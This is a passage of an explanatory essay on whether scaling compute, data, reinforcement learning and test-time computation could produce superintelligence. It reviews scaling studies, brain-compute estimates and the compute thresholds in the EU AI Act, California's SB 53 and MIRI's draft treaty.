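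Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the move to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data together account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

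If they are right, much of what looks like steady invention is a few old inventions becoming more useful as compute grows, and the third factor would shrink if developers stopped adding compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gains until developers have enough compute to use them.

Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. It also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. For example, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 3 per cent of the compute. Better data would also help explain why models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. So "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for a factor that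 may consist largely of better data.

### From loss to abilities

The formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. It gives Chinchilla a loss about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but nobody could have calculated from that difference that Chinchilla would score more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects.

One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard multiplication. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a larger model gives it 90 per cent. The larger model has learned to multiply, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0007, which slightly better prediction of punctuation could also do. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 70 times as much.

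Some abilities seem to be absent from smaller models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Researchers call these abilities "emergent" and disagree about whether the jumps are real. Genewein and colleagues write that at least some of the jumps may come from how testers measure performance.

A ten-step calculation shows how this can happen. If a model gets each step right half the time, it gets the whole calculation right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A tester who marks only the final answers therefore sees almost nothing and then a sudden leap, even though marking each step would show steady improvement.

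This is a good explanation of why a sudden jump in scores needn't mean a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters, because an engineer who needs the correct load for a beam can't use a calculation with nine correct steps out of ten. The explanation helps with forecasting only if somebody measured the steps, so a skill that nobody tested in smaller models can still come as a surprise.

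Forecasters can relate compute directly to test scores, without using loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. The curves they fitted to older models predicted the best scores of newer ones with errors below 2 per cent on four of six tests. In mathematics, however, newer models kept reaching higher scores with the same amount of pretraining compute. Pretraining compute therefore predicts some abilities quite well until developers find better training methods.

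### Joining many tests into one scale

Because models soon outgrow any single test, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale that covers 179 models. Their method resembles chess ratings, with tests in place of opponents. Every model has a capability *C*, and every test has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the test is

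1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that test. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23 per cent and GPT-5 88 per cent. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, but Ho and colleagues found that one extra unit goes with being able to complete tasks that take people about 40 times as long.

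The scale provides a unit for Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. Ho and colleagues expect capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models that share methods and data. Averaged over three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. At that rate, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 500 times the compute to go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's. But the rate differs between families, so the increase needed could be anywhere from about 190 to 6,300 times. The same uncertainty affects their estimate of algorithmic progress, which is a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50.

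Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. In this data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. The score also depends on which tests are included. Splitting one test into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, which is the same problem as dividing nursing into 20 skills. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it omits many kinds of useful work. The index is useful for comparing models and measuring the speed of progress, but it includes no score for the best human or for a large group of experts.

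Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version and reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't "reason". OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, which added two more ways to use compute: reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to take a small part of training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for it, or 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after general pretraining have now begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. For such a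 model, the simple estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out at least half of the training compute.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring the returns. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far, and *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 61 per cent, with *C*mid at 10,000 chip-hours and *B* at 1. It reaches about 41 per cent after 10,000 hours and 57 per cent after 100,000, but another 900,000 hours raise it only to just under 61 per cent.

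Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. Such forecasts let a developer drop a poor method early, though they extrapolate much less far than the ones people make about superintelligence.

More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and larger models also had higher ceilings. A flattening curve therefore shows the limit of one model trained in one way, and the limit of reinforcement learning in general may be much higher.

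It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. One way to find out is to compare a single attempt at a problem with 1,024 attempts. If the model from before reinforcement learning solves the problem even once, it already had the ability in some form.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on models from two families after training them on mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems with 1,024, so it had become more reliable over a narrower range. But on a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

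Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, so the original model might have used some of those methods with more attempts.

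Training on mathematics also changed results in other subjects, sometimes for the worse. After training on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. More compute for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't raise every ability together, and it can widen the gaps between abilities.

### Returns to test-time compute

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured the benefit of spending more compute on each answer (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Because the budgets grew by different amounts, the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

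| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
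| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra computation helped a lot in mathematics and very little with medical advice, at least with these methods. The gains also varied widely between models. The mathematics figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems. On that test, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving with more computation. A test that allows little computation can therefore underestimate the newest models most.

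Models also gain more from extra attempts when they get feedback on whether their answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. Programmers can often get this kind of feedback by running their code, while doctors may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked. Test-time compute should therefore bring larger gains in fields where answers are quick to check.

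The cost of these larger budgets is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes about a threefold improvement to better algorithms. If prices kept falling fivefold a year, an attempt that costs $10,000 today would cost $80 in three years.

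## Whether more scale would be enough

More compute has steadily raised AI systems' test scores, but no scaling law extends to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people do things that other animals can't. Adding compute fairly directly makes a system faster and allows more copies of it to run, but it is much less clear that it also makes the system think better.

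### What grows with compute

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers become faster or more plentiful. The last column of the table shows which form of superintelligence each advantage mainly helps to produce.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
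| Fast internal processing | More steps of reasoning per second, or more lines of reasoning at once | Speed |
| Large memory | Keeping far more material in mind, and memorising large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Independence from any one computer | Moving to a faster machine, perhaps even while running | Speed |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a system along with everything it has learned | Collective |
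| Shared experience | Passing what one copy learns to all the others | Collective |

The match is rough, because a system that can take more steps before it answers may also give better answers. Still, only memory directly improves the thinking itself. Digital minds may even have a disadvantage here, because a machine that can take in a whole library may never need to simplify it. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information.

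### Speed

Bostrom imagines an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a year's thinking would take about 53 minutes, and a four-year doctorate about three and a half hours.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components can work about ten million times as fast as neurons. Extra chips let a developer serve more users or run more attempts at once, but they do less to speed up a single chain of reasoning, because a language model writes one token after another and each depends on the ones before it. Genewein and colleagues add that, as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take longer than the arithmetic.

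A fast mind also has to wait for the rest of the world. At 10,000 times human speed, a biologist who left bacteria to grow for a day would have 27 years of thinking time before the result came in. Faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate a new organism or the long-range weather precisely enough to skip the real test. The biologist could spend those 27 years choosing the next experiment very carefully, and could run hundreds side by side, so biology would still speed up, but by less than 10,000-fold. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so raw speed should bring superhuman results in mathematics well before it brings them in medicine.

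### More copies

Running twice as many copies of a trained model takes roughly twice the hardware. If effective compute grew ten billion-fold in a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies for each one running today. That forecast assumes that spending keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues also give a more cautious forecast, in which only hardware and algorithms improve and the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. Work that costs a billion dollars today would then cost just under $1,000 in ten years. However, more advanced systems might need far more compute per copy, which would offset some of the saving.

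Suppose developers could run millions or billions of human-level systems, each orders of magnitude faster than today's. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a collection would not be superintelligence, even though no single copy would be better than a person. If they are right, scale is enough once general AI exists, and the main doubt is whether the world can keep supplying the money, energy and chips.

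The argument works best for jobs that can be divided into parts, such as checking every contract a bank has signed. *Superintelligence 5* gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of a job that can't be divided this way. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Suppose that 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if the advisers make their mistakes independently, but only 60 per cent of the time if they are identical copies that all make the same mistakes. Similarly, if a bank used a million copies of one model to look for fraud, they could all miss the same trick.

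Developers can make copies less alike by training them on different experience. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain by working together. They think today's groups gain mostly from doing many things at once rather than from specialising. They also expect AI groups to communicate far better than people do. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly instead of relying on layers of managers, as a human chief executive does.

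A huge increase in the number of researchers may not bring a huge increase in discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blames poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what scientists publish.

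Another commenter, apparently a physicist, replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several such sheets without a wrinkle and attaching wires in exact positions. The commenter also argued that if extra scientists added nothing, the few scientists of the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress. That seems very unlikely, and a list of "significant" advances is bound to leave out most of the work that made them possible.

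If the trouble is that research gets harder, extra copies of AI researchers should help a great deal. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, an increase of six or seven per cent a year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could have 18 times as many AI researchers in about 15 months for the same money. But the comparison covers only thinking, and 18 times as many chip designers would still have to share the same factories.

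### Better thinking

The case that compute also improves the quality of thinking rests largely on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found a pattern that recurred over 70 years of research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computation overtook those programs.

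Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess through massive search, while most computer chess researchers were trying to program human understanding of the game. Go followed 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

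Genewein and colleagues turn this into a more general argument. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, more compute means more search and therefore more intelligence.

The number of possibilities multiplies with each move a program looks ahead. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much work. With a thousand times the compute, a program that tried everything could look only about two moves further, one by each side. Genewein and colleagues write that brute force fails in virtually every domain except toy ones, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. In chess, people had to devise ways for a program to skip moves that couldn't affect its choice, which at best doubles how far ahead it can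 search with the same compute, and to learn to judge a position without playing it out.

Sutton could accept all this, because he never claimed that any program becomes brilliant with enough compute. In his examples, new methods won because they could make good use of a lot of compute. His history is a good reason to bet on such methods, but it doesn't show that researchers have already found the last one they need.

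Sutton's argument may even count against today's language models. He wanted AI systems that make their own discoveries, as people do, rather than systems with human discoveries built in. A model pretrained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. That knowledge helped enormously at the start, as expert knowledge did in chess, and it could become a limit in the same way. Reinforcement learning is closer to what Sutton had in mind, because the model finds out for itself what works.

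Some evidence for scale comes from biology. In Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer cites Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. The abilities that separate people from chimpanzees may therefore come largely from having a larger brain of the same design. But the design matters too, because rodent brains gain far fewer neurons than primate brains do as they get bigger. A neuron count also leaves out whatever language and schooling add.

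Others think language models lack something that more scale won't provide. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue that superintelligence requires the ability to build an internal simulation of a situation, revise it and act within it. They say this takes prediction, a compressed long-term memory and active learning. They distinguish predicting what will happen next from predicting what will happen if someone intervenes. A person who only watches a street learns that open umbrellas and wet pavements go together. Knowing that closing the umbrellas won't dry the pavement requires understanding what causes what, or trying it.

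Yuan and Chua propose tests, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they report no results, so they haven't shown that larger models would fail. There is some evidence that training a network only to predict can produce an internal simulation. Patel describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal state. But Othello is very simple, and a hospital ward or a divorce is much harder to reconstruct from what people write about it.

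Developers can also add memory and active learning to language models without starting again. Genewein and colleagues agree with the sceptics that pretraining alone, however large, won't lead to general AI, let alone superintelligence. Developers already combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, and researchers are working hard on models that keep learning after training. Genewein and colleagues think today's methods may develop into general AI through additions like these. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, disagreeing about how new the missing parts have to be and partly about whether to call the result "scaling".

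### The data wall

Larger models also need more text. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the amount of text has to grow with the square root of compute. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so models would need about 2.2 times as much text each year and 56 times as much after five years, while the amount people write grows far more slowly.

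Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the total stock of public human text. If trends continue, they expect the largest training sets to match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size. With demand growing 2.2-fold a year, ten times as much text would postpone the date by less than three years. Genewein and colleagues think pictures and especially video may last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

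One remedy is to let models write the text. But Genewein and colleagues report that if each model simply trains on the output of the one before, progress levels off and the models can even get worse. One reason is that rare facts drop out. Suppose that one in 100 sentences about birds mentions a particular owl, and that a model writes 100 sentences about birds for its successor. Even if each sentence has the correct one-in-100 chance of mentioning the owl, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. The successor then never learns about the owl, and neither does any model trained only on the successor's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a vast number of rare facts.

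Training on model output works much better if the developer selects which output to use. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, an automatic checker can pick out about 100 correct solutions, and a model trained on those should succeed more often. The developer can then repeat the process with the better model.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi in much this way. It searched for better moves than its network would have picked without searching, trained the network to pick those moves directly, and then searched again with the improved network. It became superhuman without studying any human games. In such cases developers can use compute to generate data, so getting past the data wall depends on how much compute they can afford.

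A good simulator can also supply new practice for as long as it runs. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. But many jobs, such as nursing and diplomacy, have neither a good simulator nor an automatic checker. Data that models generate themselves should therefore help most in mathematics and programming, where models are already strong, and make their abilities more uneven.

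In 2023, Patel's sceptic estimated that an AI that could reliably write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of compute and about 100,000 times as much data as seemed to exist. The sceptic was sure that synthetic data wouldn't close the gap. The compute estimate is ten billion times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, and no training run has come close to it. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI has since generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. The sceptic's estimate was far too high, at least for mathematics.

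The last reply to the data wall is that people learn from far less data than AI does, so a mind that needs far less must be possible. *But won't we run out of data*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument. Patel's sceptic estimates that an earlier language model was trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, a thousand times what a 20-year-old has had. The believer answers that people don't start from nothing, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the genome.

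The brain proves that little data can be enough for a learner with the right starting point, but it doesn't show how to build one. According to the website, a shortage of data will slow developers down only until they invent methods that need less. That may well be right, given how good the field has been at overcoming obstacles, but much of the progress would then come from the new methods, and the claim that compute and data are enough would be false.

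### Self-improvement

Scale might also produce the missing ideas. If developers can run a million AI researchers, those researchers can build better AI, which can then do the next round of research. Genewein and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement and compare it with human evolution. AI systems can improve the code and chips of their successors, which resembles genetic change. They can leave behind proofs, tools and other data for later systems to learn from, as people do through culture. They can also specialise, which frees effort that a group can use to grow. Weak versions of this already exist, since AI helps write research code and design chips.

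Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement takes the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and the whole infinite series fits into two years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next ones take 18, 27 and about 40 months, so progress keeps slowing even though the researchers keep getting faster. Real research would hit other limits long before it completed an infinite series, because an AI researcher has to wait for large training runs to finish and chip factories take time to build.

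Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found significant disagreement about how to interpret tests of AI's research ability. Some experts expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be that large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a view that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

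They also say the process could stall because today's systems may be unable to invent the designs that would overcome their limits. People would then have to supply the breakthrough. The evidence so far is mixed. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but when Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, their results fell well short of a recent method devised by people.

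### Is only the equipment "super"?

Even if all of this works and developers end up with a vast number of very fast systems with enormous memories, someone could object that "super" describes only the systems' equipment, not their intelligence. On this view, they would perform familiar mental operations with better resources, just as a crane lifts things as a person does but with more power. The objector could add that nothing the systems discovered would be beyond human understanding, because an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time.

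"Enough" time could be more than a person has. A system that thinks for a year at 10,000 times human speed does 10,000 years of human work. Even if a person could follow that work a hundred times as fast as a human could do it, following it would take a century. The objection would also apply to people and apes. If Herculano-Houzel is right about neurons, a human brain is in large part an ape's brain with more of them, yet hardly anyone concludes that people are no more intelligent than apes.

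The difference between equipment and intelligence doesn't matter for definitions based on performance, but it does for people who want to keep such systems under control. If the work consists of steps that a person could follow, a hundred reviewers could divide that century of reading among themselves or check a sample. Extra reviewers wouldn't help if the work contained ideas that no human could understand.

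### What researchers expect

The heads of the leading laboratories are the most confident. Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Sarma and colleagues class him as a "scaling maximalist", but his prediction, too, relies on a loop in which AI that is good at programming and research helps to build the next generation. Both men run companies that need investors to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computers, so they have a strong interest in being believed.

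LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) wouldn't produce human-level AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks LLMs lack a model of the world, any grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He proposes a system that learns by observing the world and predicts abstract features of it instead of the next token. Even so, in 2024 he thought human-level AI might be only "several years if not a decade" away, but added that it could take much longer. Gary Marcus, another critic, is more pessimistic and doubts how far neural networks can go.

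Most academics seemed to side with LeCun in a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Teun van der Weij reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve general AI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were from universities and 19 per cent from companies.

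The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and AAAI (2025) warns of self-selection in the part on robots and bodies, which only 31 per cent of respondents answered. The question was also ambiguous. According to The Decoder, AAAI (2025) criticised current systems for being unable to learn continuously. Someone who expected developers to fix that within two years could still have answered "very unlikely", because the fix would be a new approach. The question was also about reaching general AI, and a respondent could consistently think that general AI needs new ideas and that a billion fast copies of it would be a superintelligence.

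*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute carried out in April and May 2026. The survey didn't cover scaling, but it shows that most experts expect general AI much later than the laboratories do. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every desk job, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

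The same experts seem to have underestimated near-term progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to do better on existing tests, so higher scores won't persuade many people. Unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps would be more informative tests. If the models were still unreliable at these after such a large increase in compute, LeCun's side would have a much stronger case.

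## Attempts to state the threshold as a number

The dispute about scale would be easier to settle if we knew how much compute superintelligence needs. Researchers have estimated the computing power of the human brain, lawmakers have written amounts of training compute into law, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Nobody has shown that superintelligence begins at any of these numbers, and most of the people who proposed them never said that it did.

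### Using the brain as a yardstick

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He scaled up from the retina, which he estimated detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied that by 100,000 because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

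Bostrom's 1998 paper used Moravec's figure as its lower estimate and calculated the upper one from the number of connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each. If every connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal holds about five bits, the total is roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. This is about a thousand times Moravec's figure, largely because it counts every signal, even if a program could do the same job without copying them all.

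Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating the answer. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. Both figures assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

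All three estimates are for running a mind. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the compute needed to train one. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that without being better than the best humans at everything, so Cotra's figures were not meant as a threshold for superintelligence.

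Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation that one brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest is the computation that the nervous systems of all our ancestors have done since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the anchors in between, she used the size of the brain or the genome to guess how large a neural network would have to be and how much training it would need. She spread her forecast over all the anchors and gave most of the weight to the middle ones.

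Current models have passed some of these figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost ten times the lifetime anchor, and the model was months behind the strongest ones. The chip in the European Commission's worked example performs 989 trillion operations per second at full speed, almost exactly Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. V4-Pro uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates, two for each of its 49 billion active parameters. If arithmetic were the only limit, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would let it generate about 10,000 tokens, or 7,000 words, every second.

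If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, developers now have hardware on the scale of a brain. The comparison doesn't prove him wrong, because he assumed the right software and V4-Pro may not be it. Much of the brain's computing also goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which V4-Pro doesn't do. Even an exact figure for one brain would not show how much more computing is needed to outperform every individual person, let alone a research field of 30,000 people.

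The anchors are no better for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because the highest is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, getting from V4-Pro to the evolution anchor would take about 23 years, so a forecaster could use the anchors to defend almost any date up to about 2050. Cotra also based her requirements on 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms need less compute to achieve the same result.

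### Amounts of compute in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on developers of smaller models that do. The Commission can also change the figure as the technology develops.

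California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting requirement at the same figure, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

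The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go much further. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 is as fast as the chip in the Commission's example, so at the rate the Commission assumes, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

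| Amount of training compute | FLOP |
|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10²² |
| MIRI's draft treaty: ban begins | 10²⁴ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53: frontier model | 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

MIRI's limit is the only one of the legal figures meant to prevent superintelligence, and it is also the lowest. It would have banned V4-Pro, which anyone can download and which nobody considers superintelligent. A limit below existing models makes sense to people who think nobody knows how close the danger is, because it leaves a margin for error. The European and Californian figures only identify the small number of developers who must do extra testing and reporting.

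### How better methods wear down a fixed limit

A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A developer could then build a model as capable as one the European rules cover today while staying well below the 10²⁵ FLOP that triggers them. Researchers' estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely, and the table shows how much the outcome depends on it.

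| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Compute for the same result after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²⁰ |

OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. That drop reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, so the compute needed has presumably fallen more slowly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale, small developers benefit less, and a fixed compute limit should remain effective against them for longer.

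Legislators could keep up for a while by lowering the limit every year. But after ten years of threefold annual improvement, a limit that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would have fallen to 1.7 × 10²⁰, which one H100 could do in about four days. A government would then have to monitor every office with a good computer. This is a good reason for MIRI's draft to restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs.

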